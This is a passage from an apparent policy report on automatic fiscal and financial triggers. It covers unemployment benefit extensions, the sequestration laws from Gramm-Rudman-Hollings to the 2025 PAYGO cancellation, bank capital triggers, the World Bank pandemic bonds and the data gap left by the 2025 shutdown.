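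Even if every state had adopted the optional trigger, it would have switched on late in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the national unemployment rate did not reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months after the recession began. People who were already long-term unemployed when the recession started would have spent most of those ten months without benefits.

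### Congress passes temporary extensions instead

Congress created Extended Benefits to end the need for temporary programs, but it passed another one in 1971, a year later. It did so again in 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). The five extensions since 1982 added between 6 and 53 weeks. After 2008, some people could claim for 99 weeks: 26 weeks of regular benefits, 53 weeks from the emergency extension and 20 weeks of Extended Benefits.

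Because these programs are temporary, Congress must keep renewing them, and it has often missed the deadline. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues recount. At today's average benefit, a claimant loses $1,900 in a four-week lapse. Even if Congress later pays for the missing weeks, the claimant still has to cover the rent in the meantime. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found in earlier work that households cut their spending sharply when benefits run out, even though they could have predicted the date.

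In January 2014 the maximum number of additional weeks of benefits dropped from 67 to zero because Congress let the program expire. People at every stage of a long job search lost their benefits at the same time. A trigger with several steps would cut benefits this sharply only if unemployment collapsed.

A lapse in 2020 reduced the amount of benefits rather than their duration. Congress had added $600 a week to claimants' payments, but the supplement expired on July 25 and Congress did not restore it until December 27, at $300 a week. Someone who was out of work for all 22 weeks in between missed $13,200 in supplements at the original rate, though President Trump used a disaster relief law to replace part of the money for about six weeks.

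### The 2022 simulation

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues asked whether automatic triggers would have done better than Congress. They simulated individual workers in each state from 1996 to 2019. Each week, a simulated worker was employed, on temporary layoff, unemployed and eligible for benefits, unemployed and ineligible, or outside the labor force. They set the chances of moving between these groups so that the totals matched official data. They could then apply any rule for extending benefits and count how many weeks of benefits people would have claimed.

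They tested 18 rules on the period from 2001 to 2015, by combining three choices:

- A national version of the Sahm rule, which fires when average unemployment is half a point above its recent low, would add 0, 26 or 52 weeks of benefits for six months.
- A state's own unemployment rate would add 26 weeks above 6.5 percent, or 26, 39 and 52 weeks at 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent, or those same three steps plus 13 weeks at 5.5 percent.
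- When the trigger turned off, claimants would either lose their remaining weeks immediately, as they do now, or keep some or all of them.

The economists judged how well each rule directed benefits to weak labor markets by calculating the average unemployment rate and the average number of vacancies per unemployed person in the places and months where people received the extra weeks. Adding the early national trigger did not improve targeting in any combination. That trigger can fire when unemployment is very low and has only started to rise, so more of the extra weeks go to people with a better chance of finding work.

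Early triggers based on each state's own unemployment rate were even less reliable than the national trigger. Within six months of the national trigger firing, unemployment rose by at least another percentage point in about half of the state cases and fell in none. The state triggers often fired when unemployment was about to stay flat or fall, partly because the first estimates of state unemployment are inaccurate.

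Congress's extensions compared well with all of these rules. They covered about as many weeks as the version with four steps and no early trigger, or the version with three steps and a 26-week early trigger. On average, people received the extra weeks in weaker labor markets than they would have under an automatic rule that cost the same.

This is a point in favor of discretion, but Congress scores well on targeting partly because it acts slowly. Extensions that start after unemployment has risen will score well whether or not they arrived in time. Someone who exhausted their benefits early in the recession had no more income than someone who did so at its peak. The comparison also covers only two recessions, and its coverage figures don't account for changes in how people look for work when benefits last longer.

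The cost result is more useful to supporters of triggers. Because Congress has extended benefits in every recent recession, an automatic program with three or four steps would have cost about the same. The additional cost is close to zero compared with what Congress has done in the past, but not compared with current law.

### Gruber's case for triggers

Jonathan Gruber still favors triggers, mainly because they would reduce uncertainty. In *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* (Dizikes, 2022), he says Congress often decides whether to extend benefits at the last minute or after they have expired. A trigger would let people know in advance how long their benefits will last, so they could plan their spending and job search. People who still have jobs might also feel less need to save in case they lose them, which would support demand in a recession.

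Gruber and his coauthors add that Congress may be less generous in future than it was in the past. A trigger protects claimants from a stalemate, but a simulation of years when Congress did eventually act doesn't capture that benefit. This protection probably matters more than the difference in targeting, because an extension that comes too early wastes some money, while a failure to extend leaves people with no benefits.

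Gruber blames the lack of reform on budget rules. CBO must compare a proposed trigger with current law, which contains no emergency extension, so the trigger looks like new spending. "If Congress is going to do it anyway, that has a zero cost," he said. He accepts that a lower threshold might get people benefits a month earlier but would also produce more false triggers.

### What data errors show about longer benefits

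The harm from a false trigger depends on what longer benefits do to the labor market. The usual objection is that people who can claim for longer take longer to find a job, which raises unemployment. This is hard to test because high unemployment also causes the extensions. States with longer benefits would have higher unemployment even if the benefits had no effect.

*The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) uses errors in the unemployment data to get around this problem. Suppose unemployment is really 6.5 percent in two states, but the first estimates are 6.6 percent in one and 6.3 percent in the other. Only the state with the higher estimate extends its benefits. Because the two labor markets were equally weak, if unemployment then rises more in the state with the extension, the longer benefits are the likely cause. The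 paper compares the weeks of benefits each state actually offered with the weeks it would have offered under the revised data, and uses only the difference to estimate the effect of longer benefits.

They found that the extensions of the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, while the national rate roughly doubled, from about 5 to 10 percent. The errors produce fairly modest differences between states, so the estimate for a national extension from 26 to 99 weeks assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the length of the extension. If the result is right, a false trigger costs the government some money but does little damage to employment, which is a reason to set the thresholds lower.

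### Proposed repairs

In *Recession Ready*, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese had already proposed changes to Extended Benefits. Their plan would abolish the look-back test and have the federal government pay the whole cost, according to a summary by The Hamilton Project, a policy group in Washington. New triggers would extend eligibility to 60 weeks when a state's unemployment rate crossed 9 percent and to 73 weeks when it crossed 10 percent. Everyone on unemployment benefits in a state where the program was active would receive an extra $50 a week. The plan would also expand eligibility for regular benefits and encourage more people to claim them, which would make the insured rate a better indicator.

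In July 2025 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a more ambitious bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). It has the same four steps as the most generous version in the 2022 simulation: 13, 26, 39 and 52 weeks at unemployment rates of 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent. It has no look-back test, and states could not decline the triggers. Every state would also qualify for 13 weeks if the national average reached 5.5 percent, or if it rose half a point above its low of the previous year, as in the Sahm rule. That last trigger would turn off only when the three-month average had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5 percent, and was less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger switched on.

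The bill addresses most of the causes of failure. The federal government would pay the full cost, and the program would be exempt from sequestration. The bill would remove the 120 percent test from the insured-rate trigger and count people on Extended Benefits in the rate, so the rate would no longer fall just because claimants moved from regular benefits to Extended Benefits. Claimants could finish their extra weeks after the trigger turned off, according to a summary of the bill from Senator Bennet's office (2025). States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. Without that minimum, full federal funding might encourage a state to cut its own benefits and let the federal extension replace them in a recession.

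Under these rules, the District of Columbia's average of 6.6 percent in early 2026 would have provided 26 extra weeks instead of none. Some of those weeks would still have been available in June, when the District's rate was 6.0 percent. The federal look-back would have become harder to pass by then, because the rate had been 6.2 percent a year earlier.

The half-point trigger is harder to defend. It would have switched on in every state in July 2024, when the country was not in a recession. Extending benefits then would have cost far less than sending a payment to every adult, because only people who had exhausted their regular benefits would have received anything. But the 2022 simulation suggests that the other triggers would direct money to weaker labor markets without the half-point trigger. Its main advantage is for people who are already long-term unemployed when a recession begins.

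The bill also would not help people who stop looking for work, since the total unemployment rate excludes them. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 because thousands of people had left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Wyden's bill would, however, create a separate $250 weekly allowance for job seekers without regular coverage, such as the self-employed and people entering the labor force.

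The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee. Between the start of 2025 and July 2026, Congress enacted only one change to unemployment insurance, a ban on paying federal unemployment benefits to people who had earned $1 million or more in the previous year. CBO expected the ban to reduce spending by less than $500,000 over a decade.

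## What happened when Congress bound itself to automatic spending cuts?

Congress has tried to automate budget cuts as well as aid such as Extended Benefits, usually hoping that it would never have to carry out the cuts. Since 1985, several laws have relied on sequestration, the penalty trigger described earlier. The table compares four of them.

| Law | What causes a cut | Cuts that took effect | Outcome |
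|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings (1985) | Forecast deficit is above a yearly target | 1986, 1988, 1990 | Congress replaced the targets in 1990 |
| Statutory Pay-As-You-Go (2010) | New laws add to the deficit | None | Still in force |
| Budget Control Act (2011) | No deficit deal by January 2012 | From 2013 | Spending caps ended in 2021, but some cuts continue |
| Fiscal Responsibility Act (2023) | Stopgap funding is still in place on April 30 | None | Covered only 2024 and 2025 |

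The laws treat two kinds of spending differently. Discretionary spending is money that Congress approves each year, such as funding for the military or medical research. Mandatory spending, such as Medicare, follows from laws that stay in force. All years here are federal fiscal years, which begin on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and its deficit targets

By 1985 the deficit had reached $212 billion, or 5.1 percent of GDP, and Congress had to raise the legal limit on federal debt. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings added to the debt bill a plan to balance the budget within six years. *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes how it worked. The law set a maximum deficit of $171.9 billion for 1986, falling to zero in 1991, and left Congress and the president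 to find the savings. In most years, if the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion above the target, the president had to cancel enough spending to meet the target. Half the cuts would come from defense and half from other programs. Gramm later said the purpose was to have "the threat of the sequester force compromise and action."

Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and many other programs were exempt, which made the cuts to other programs deeper. Suppose nondefense programs cost $400 billion and have to lose $10 billion. Each would lose 2.5 percent if nothing were exempt, but if $300 billion is exempt, the rest lose 10 percent. A program that Congress had already cut could lose money again because other programs had grown.

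The trigger depended on a forecast of the deficit, so a more optimistic forecast could prevent a cut. Suppose the target is $100 billion and officials expect a deficit of $115 billion. If they assume slightly faster growth and $6 billion more in tax revenue, the forecast falls to $109 billion. That is within the margin the law allows, so it requires no cut. If the growth never comes, the deficit is still $115 billion, but the law doesn't require a cut to make up for the error.

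Officials could also change the figures without changing policy. They measured the deficit once, in August, and updated that figure in October only to account for new laws. If the government moved a $3 billion payday from the last day of one fiscal year to the first day of the next, it appeared to save $3 billion but paid the same wages. Selling a public asset also reduced one year's deficit without changing what the government would spend or collect afterward.

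Cuts took effect in 1986, 1988 and 1990, though Congress later rescinded those for 1988, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. CRS calculated that the deficit still exceeded its target by an average of about $60 billion in those three years. The largest gap was in 1990, when the deficit was $221 billion and the target was $100 billion.

A deficit target also works against the automatic stabilizers. They increase the deficit in a recession, so the target would require spending cuts just as the economy weakened. The 1985 law let Congress suspend the targets if growth was very low, but only by passing a joint resolution.

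### Bowsher v. Synar and the 1987 repair

The 1985 law gave the final calculation to the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He reviewed estimates from CBO and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget agency, and reported how much to cut. The president had to order exactly those cuts.

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, so the Court treated him as an agent of Congress. Deciding what the president must cut is part of carrying out a law, and the separation of powers prevents Congress from giving that job to an official it controls. Estimating a deficit requires judgment, even though the calculation looked mechanical. Under the law's fallback, Congress had to vote for the cuts itself, so they were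 no longer automatic.

Congress repaired the trigger in 1987 by basing the cuts on a report from the director of OMB. This solved the constitutional problem but gave the forecast to an official who worked for the president, and presidents also want to avoid cuts. The new law limited OMB's freedom in making the forecast by requiring it to use CBO's technical methods. Congress also moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993 and raised the 1990 deficit target from $36 billion to $100 billion.

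The threat of automatic cuts finally produced a large budget deal in 1990. The deficit target for 1991 was $64 billion, and OMB forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion. Closing that gap would have meant cutting programs subject to sequestration by 34.7 percent in defense and 31.6 percent elsewhere. President George H.W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years.

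The deal replaced the deficit targets with yearly caps on discretionary spending and a pay-as-you-go rule, which required Congress to offset new tax cuts and new mandatory spending with other savings. Under the old targets, a recession could put Congress in breach even if it had passed nothing. The new rules applied only to what Congress did, so there was less reason to manipulate the economic forecast. They lasted until 2002, but Congress became less willing to obey them after the budget moved into surplus in 1998. It avoided cuts of $6.8 billion for 2000 and $10.5 billion for 2001, according to CRS's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (2001). In December 2002 it set the pay-as-you-go balances to zero, which effectively ended the rule.

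### The Budget Control Act and the failed committee

In 2011, with the government again close to its debt limit, the Budget Control Act raised the limit and capped discretionary spending for ten years. It also created a joint committee of the House and Senate to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings. If no bill saving at least $1.2 trillion became law by January 15, 2012, automatic reductions would begin in 2013 (Lynch and Driessen, 2022, *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits*). The committee recommended nothing, and the 2013 cap fell from $546 billion to $492 billion for defense and from $501 billion to $458 billion for other programs.

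Congress delayed the cuts by two months and made them smaller. On March 1, 2013, President Obama ordered cuts of $85.3 billion, which Congress reduced to $80.5 billion later that month, according to GAO.

GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014) covers 23 agencies. Seven put more than 770,000 employees on unpaid leave for one to seven days. Nineteen cut back on hiring, and sixteen delayed or reduced contracts or grants for their main work. GAO could not measure many of the other effects, partly because some grants are paid late in the year and agencies lacked data. Most agencies had started planning in 2012 but put off decisions because they did not know whether the cuts would happen. This was the first sequestration in more than twenty years, and agencies no longer knew how to apply one to some programs.

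Reason argued that the cuts were hardly a catastrophe, since they came to about 2 percent of a $3.65 trillion budget and fell largely on things like travel, training and hiring. In *Sequestration Report Highlights Detriments of Budgeting by Crisis*, the Center for Effective Government objected that agencies had relied on temporary measures such as hiring freezes and deferred maintenance. It also noted that federal prosecutors' offices had 45 fewer attorneys than the year before and filed over 1,600 fewer cases. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agency can postpone repairs for a year with little visible effect, but the damage grows if it postpones them every year.

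After 2013, the automatic process lowered the discretionary caps in advance, and Congress chose what to fund within them. Congress then raised the caps in four two-year deals. The table shows the combined defense and nondefense caps for each year, based on the figures Lynch and Driessen list.

| Years | Original 2011 caps | After the automatic reduction | Final caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | $5,437 billion | $4,972 billion | $5,163 billion |
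| 2018–2021 | $4,780 billion | $4,423 billion | $5,040 billion |
| Total | $10,217 billion | $9,395 billion | $10,203 billion |

The automatic reduction was supposed to lower the caps by $822 billion, but Congress restored all but $14 billion. The caps stayed well below their original levels until 2017 but were well above them from 2018. Deals for the earlier years added an average of $38 billion a year, while the 2018 deal added $148 billion, according to CRS's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*.

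Lawmakers could also spend outside the caps. The act exempted emergencies and "overseas contingency operations," the budget's term for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and related activity. If Congress labeled $10 billion of military spending as war funding, the cap rose by $10 billion. Between 2012 and March 2019, Congress applied this label to $723 billion, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Roundup* (2019). CRS's *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* reports that war funding made up 73 percent of all exempted spending and emergencies another 20 percent. Some of this money would have been necessary under any budget rule, so the total doesn't measure how much Congress evaded the caps. But the parties did come to negotiate over the amount of war funding, and the 2015 deal included nonbinding targets for it.

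The cuts to mandatory spending have lasted much longer. They were due to end in 2021, but Congress has repeatedly extended them, and they now run through 2032, according to OMB (2025). All four deals that raised the caps included an extension. Official estimates count cuts in later years as savings, so Congress could extend the cuts to mandatory programs to help pay for smaller cuts to discretionary ones.

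### Statutory Pay-As-You-Go and the disappearing balances

In 2010 Congress brought back the pay-as-you-go rule. OMB keeps two scorecards, one for the average yearly cost of new laws over five years and the other over ten years. If the laws passed in a session cost $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten, OMB enters $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. If either scorecard shows a cost when the session ends, the president must order cuts to mandatory spending large enough to cover the higher figure. Social Security and many programs for people with low incomes are exempt, and Medicare can be cut by no more than 4 percent.

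No president has ordered a cut under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, although Congress has passed many laws that increased the deficit. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) shows how Congress has avoided these cuts. Between 2010 and 2025, 82 laws kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, usually through a sentence in the law itself or by labeling a provision as an emergency. These exclusions removed $10.2 trillion in costs from the ten-year scorecard. The largest was $3.9 trillion, for a 2012 law that made most of the expiring Bush-era tax cuts permanent. Another five laws set existing balances to zero, which removed $6.8 trillion more.

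The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 was harder to exempt. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Senators can object to provisions that are extraneous to the budget, and a sentence excluding the law from the scorecards could have counted as extraneous, according to CRS's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. The law's costs therefore went onto the scorecards.

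According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CBO report warns of nearly $500B in potential Medicare cuts*, CBO estimated that the law could lead to $415 billion in cuts under the rule in 2026. Medicare's 4 percent limit would have capped its share at about $45 billion, leaving $370 billion to come from other programs, which had only about $120 billion in eligible funding. Even if OMB had canceled all of that funding, the total, including the Medicare cuts, would have been only about two-fifths of the amount required.

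Congress used a government funding bill, which became law on November 12, 2025, to cancel the penalty. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) lists the balances from that year's laws as $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year on the ten-year one. One sentence in the funding law set both balances to zero for every future year, which canceled the cuts rather than postponing them. In the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits*, Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that the sentence had nothing to do with appropriations and that its sponsors put it in the funding bill because that bill was going to get 60 votes.

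OMB also disputed that the law had increased the deficit. The scorecards include the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts, which would otherwise have expired. The administration argued that the baseline should assume their extension, in which case the 2025 law saves $1.4 trillion over ten years. OMB still used the statutory method for the official balances, but the dispute shows how much a trigger can depend on the baseline its drafters choose.

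In June 2026 President Trump signed the Secure America Act, which funds immigration enforcement through 2029, according to the White House's *S. 2 Signed into Law* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House GOP Sends Immigration Enforcement Funding Bill to Trump* (2026) reports that the act provides $69.5 billion and also passed through reconciliation. A scorecard that OMB posted the same month, *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), still showed zero, but it listed only one law, from January. If the government spends the money within five years and no other law offsets it, the act will add about $14 billion a year to the five-year scorecard.

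That balance would require cuts after the session ends in January 2027, unless Congress removes it first. Congress would most likely do so in another funding bill, and KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) notes that in November it still had to settle government funding. The balance could have been much larger if Senate Republicans had passed a $350 billion package, mostly for defense. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that their last attempt had stalled because many of them did not want to end their time in power by adding to the debt, but it did not report that they were worried about automatic cuts.

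### The Fiscal Responsibility Act and late budgets

The 2023 act, part of another agreement on the debt limit, had the narrower purpose of making Congress finish its annual spending bills. Congress often misses the October 1 deadline for these bills and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's funding.

For 2024, the Fiscal Responsibility Act capped defense at $886 billion and other discretionary spending at $704 billion. If any agency was still on a short-term continuing resolution on January 1, the caps would change to $850 billion and $736 billion, according to CRS's *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2024* (2024). OMB would enforce the new caps with automatic cuts on April 30 if the appropriations bills were still unfinished. The penalty lowered the defense cap by $37 billion but raised the cap on other spending by $33 billion.

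Missing the deadline could therefore cut domestic programs less than meeting it. In January 2024, CBO calculated that these programs would lose 5 percent if Congress missed the April deadline, but 9 percent if Congress met it by extending existing funding for the rest of the year, because the ordinary caps would then apply. By March, Congress had passed half of its spending bills, and the penalty for missing the deadline had shrunk to 1 percent of defense funding and nothing for domestic programs, according to CBO's *An Update About Implementing the Statutory Limits on Discretionary Funding* (2024). Congress passed the remaining bills before the deadline, and no cuts followed.

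The following year Congress missed the January date again, and the defense cap automatically fell by $45 billion. OMB told agencies to "continue as normal" and not to make cuts in anticipation, according to CRS's *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2025* (2025). In March 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the year. The penalty was meant to encourage regular spending bills, but the resolution counted as full-year funding, so the ordinary caps returned. CBO's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2025* estimates that funding was about $5 billion below the caps, which adjustments, mostly for emergencies, had raised by $158 billion.

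The deadline may have helped, since Congress settled full-year funding in March of both years. But that was almost six months late, and the act gave Congress little reason to finish sooner.

### Did sequestration fail?

Sequestration has mostly failed to force Congress to reduce deficits. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings missed its targets, the 2011 committee failed to agree, and Congress has canceled every cut that the 2010 law would have required.

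The evidence that the Budget Control Act restrained spending is strongest for 2013 to 2017. Final caps in that period were $274 billion lower than the original 2011 caps, a reduction of about 5 percent. Federal spending averaged 23.7 percent of GDP from 2009 to 2011 and 20.7 percent from 2012 to 2019. Lynch and Driessen attribute the decline to the Act and to the end of the recession's stimulus programs, so the caps explain only part of it. The recovery also increased GDP, which would have lowered the percentage even if spending had stayed the same.

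The 2010 law may have discouraged some smaller bills. When Congress first reset the scorecards to zero, in 2018, it erased a ten-year balance of $55 billion in savings. The laws left on the scorecards had therefore saved more than they cost. But by then Congress had excluded two laws that together cost more than $5 trillion over ten years. The rule could plausibly make a committee find $200 million to pay for a minor program while having no effect on the laws that matter most for the deficit.

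The evidence on bargaining is also mixed. The threatened cuts of 1990 led to a real deficit agreement. After 2013, the automatic cuts gave both parties a reason to negotiate every two years, and each deal raised the defense and nondefense caps, according to CRS's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*. These deals made budgets more predictable, but their main purpose was to avoid the automatic cuts, and by 2018 they allowed more spending than the original caps had.

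### When a penalty is credible

A penalty trigger can force a deal only if each side dislikes the penalty more than the deal on offer. In 2011, both sides preferred the cuts to accepting the other's terms. Many Republicans disliked defense cuts but disliked tax increases more. Many Democrats disliked domestic cuts, but the penalty exempted Social Security and Medicaid, which a large deal might have reduced. Exemptions protect vulnerable people if the cuts take effect, but they give defenders of the exempt programs less reason to negotiate.

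Both sides must also believe that the automatic cuts will happen. Suppose a party would suffer 6 points of political damage from a deal and 10 from the cuts. If the cuts are certain, it takes the deal. Now suppose Congress has an even chance of cancelling the cuts, and cancellation would embarrass the party enough to do 1 point of damage. The expected damage from waiting is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5 points, so the party waits. If the chance of cancellation is only 20 percent, the expected damage is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 1) = 8.2 points, and the party takes the deal.

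A harsher penalty does more damage if the cuts happen, but it also gives both parties a stronger reason to cancel them together. In 1990, cuts of about a third were severe enough to frighten both parties, and there was a deficit deal both could accept. The cuts required by the 2025 law were also severe, but there was no such deal. Republicans would have had to undo much of a law they had just passed, and Democrats did not want Medicare cut because of a law they had opposed, so canceling the penalty was the easiest choice for both.

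A moderate penalty is easier to carry out, but the parties may accept it, as they did for a while after 2013. Congress could make the cuts harder to cancel by requiring more votes. The Senate's usual 60-vote requirement already does this to some extent, but it is little protection when both parties want to cancel the cuts.

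## How can the measurement behind a trigger fail or be manipulated?

Congress avoided most of its automatic cuts by voting to cancel them. A trigger can also fail without a vote if the number it depends on is late, missing or easy to change.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The usual, simpler version of Goodhart's law is that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well. For example, officials in the 1980s had a reason to make deficit forecasts optimistic once a high forecast could trigger cuts. Goodhart's law applies when people change their behavior because of the trigger, but an indicator can also fail when nobody is trying to influence it.

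### Bank capital falls too late

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. In 1991, after a wave of failures among savings institutions, Congress required regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, a system called prompt corrective action. The table shows the tiers as of 2011. Regulators have since raised some of the figures.

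| Tier | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

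Risk weighting counts risky loans more heavily than safe assets such as government bonds. A bank that fails any of the three tests drops out of the top two tiers. An undercapitalized bank must produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators generally have to close a bank within 90 days if it falls into a fifth tier, for banks whose tangible equity is 2 percent of assets or less.

Capital lags because it falls only when a bank records a loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes $92 million, so its capital is 8 percent of its assets. Borrowers then stop paying on $10 million of loans. The ratio stays at 8 percent until the bank records a loss. If it later writes off $5 million, it has $3 million of capital and $95 million of assets, a ratio of 3.2 percent. On this test the bank drops from well capitalized to undercapitalized in one report, months after the loans went bad.

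The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test of the system. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), 569 banks fell below the adequate tier between 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the losses were about as large a share of assets as at banks that failed without going through the process. Nearly half of the 270 had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Only 30 of the 569 were still open and in sound condition at the end of the period.

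These figures don't count banks that raised capital early to avoid the lower tiers, so they probably understate the benefits. But regulators often knew about the problems long before the trigger fired. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action until the last days, or none at all. GAO had already found in 1991, the year the law passed, that capital typically fell after other signs of trouble.

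Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. At the end of 2022, its parent company had reported a core capital ratio of 12.1 percent. The rules let the company ignore unrealized losses on bonds it might sell, and the Federal Reserve calculates that including them would have lowered the ratio to 10.4 percent. That would still have been well above the threshold for corrective action.

A trigger based on a different indicator, the liquidity coverage ratio, could have fired almost a year before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the money likely to leave during 30 days of stress, and the full standard requires at least 100 percent. The Federal Reserve estimates that the bank's parent company was below 100 percent at the end of every month from March 2022, and at 83 percent in February 2023. However, a 2018 law and the rules that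 followed it had exempted the company from the full standard. It would have passed the looser version, due to apply to it from late 2023, in every one of those months. The ratio would therefore have given earlier warning only with the stricter threshold, and the company might have managed its cash differently if the full standard had applied.

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on measures other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. GAO reports that regulators considered the idea, and according to JD Supra, GAO repeated the recommendation after the 2023 failures. Such triggers would produce more false alarms. In September 2010 regulators had 860 banks on their list of problem institutions, almost three times the number that had failed since 2006. Restricting every bank on the list would have caught more failures early, but it would also have limited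 lending by many banks that could have recovered.

### The pandemic bonds had too many conditions

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to insure poor countries against epidemics. Investors earned interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, which the World Bank would use to fight the disease. Artemis, which reports on this kind of insurance, puts the total protection at $425 million, of which $320 million came from the bonds and the rest from similar contracts called swaps.

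The conditions varied by disease. Strohecker reported for Reuters that the bonds would pay $45 million at 250 confirmed Ebola deaths and make a second payment at 750. But the disease also had to spread across a border. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 had killed 2,169 people when GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* reported that the bonds had paid nothing. Reportedly, too few people had died in any other country for them to pay.

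The World Bank designed the bonds for epidemics that cross borders, so they worked as written. But whether an epidemic has crossed a border is a poor measure of how much help a country needs. If the purpose was to get money quickly to a poor country with a deadly outbreak, the trigger failed to fire when it should have.

Covid-19 easily met the cross-border test, but the bonds had several other conditions. These included more than 250 cases, at least 250 deaths in developing countries, and a wait of more than 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, according to the British Government Actuary's Department (2021). The safer of the two classes of bonds required more than 2,500 deaths, including more than 20 in a second country, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Cases in eligible countries also had to be growing fast enough, and an outside modeling firm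 had to confirm that they were.

The 12 weeks ended in late March 2020, and the firm confirmed in mid-April that the last condition had been met, about five weeks after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the total cover. It averaged about $3 million for each of 64 countries.

Each condition added to a trigger is another way for it to miss a real emergency. If an emergency has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five conditions, and the chances are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of meeting all five. The true figure would be higher, because a severe outbreak tends to meet several conditions at once. But a waiting period delays the money however severe the outbreak is.

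The conditions also made the insurance cheaper. Investors who expect to lose everything once in 20 years need about 5 percent a year to break even, but if looser conditions double the risk, they need about 10 percent. Poor countries, or the donors who pay on their behalf, would have to cover the difference.

The World Bank's remedy was a separate cash fund with flexible rules. It paid $61.4 million to fight Ebola in Congo, and the money arrived within days of approval, according to the World Bank (2020). But a committee had to approve each payment, so a country could not count on the money in advance. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020.

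### The missing unemployment rate of October 2025

The monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate asks households about one week. During the government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, nobody conducted the interviews. Employers can look up old payroll records, but officials cannot run the household survey after the fact, as Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explained in Fortune (2025). The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, and neither does California, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Federal Shutdown's Aftermath Further Delays California Labor Market Data Reporting* (2025).

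The shutdown also disrupted the September and November data. The September figures came out almost seven weeks late. For November, the Census Bureau extended the interviews to the end of the month, but only 64 percent of households responded, the lowest share on record. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points between September and November for the change to be statistically significant, compared with the usual 0.21 for a one-month change.

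The missing October figure could affect triggers that use a three-month average very differently, depending on their wording. The optional Extended Benefits trigger uses the latest three months for which every state has published data. Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 6.0 percent in August, 6.3 in September, 6.7 in October and 7.0 in November. The average for the last three months is 6.7 percent, which is above the 6.5 percent threshold, so the benefit extension starts. Without the October figure, the latest three published months are August, September and November, which average 6.4 percent, so the extension does not start.

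A law that required three consecutive months of data would have had no new average after September's until the January figures came out. The gap also affects look-back tests. In late 2026 and again in late 2027, any comparison with the autumn of 2025 has to work around the missing month.

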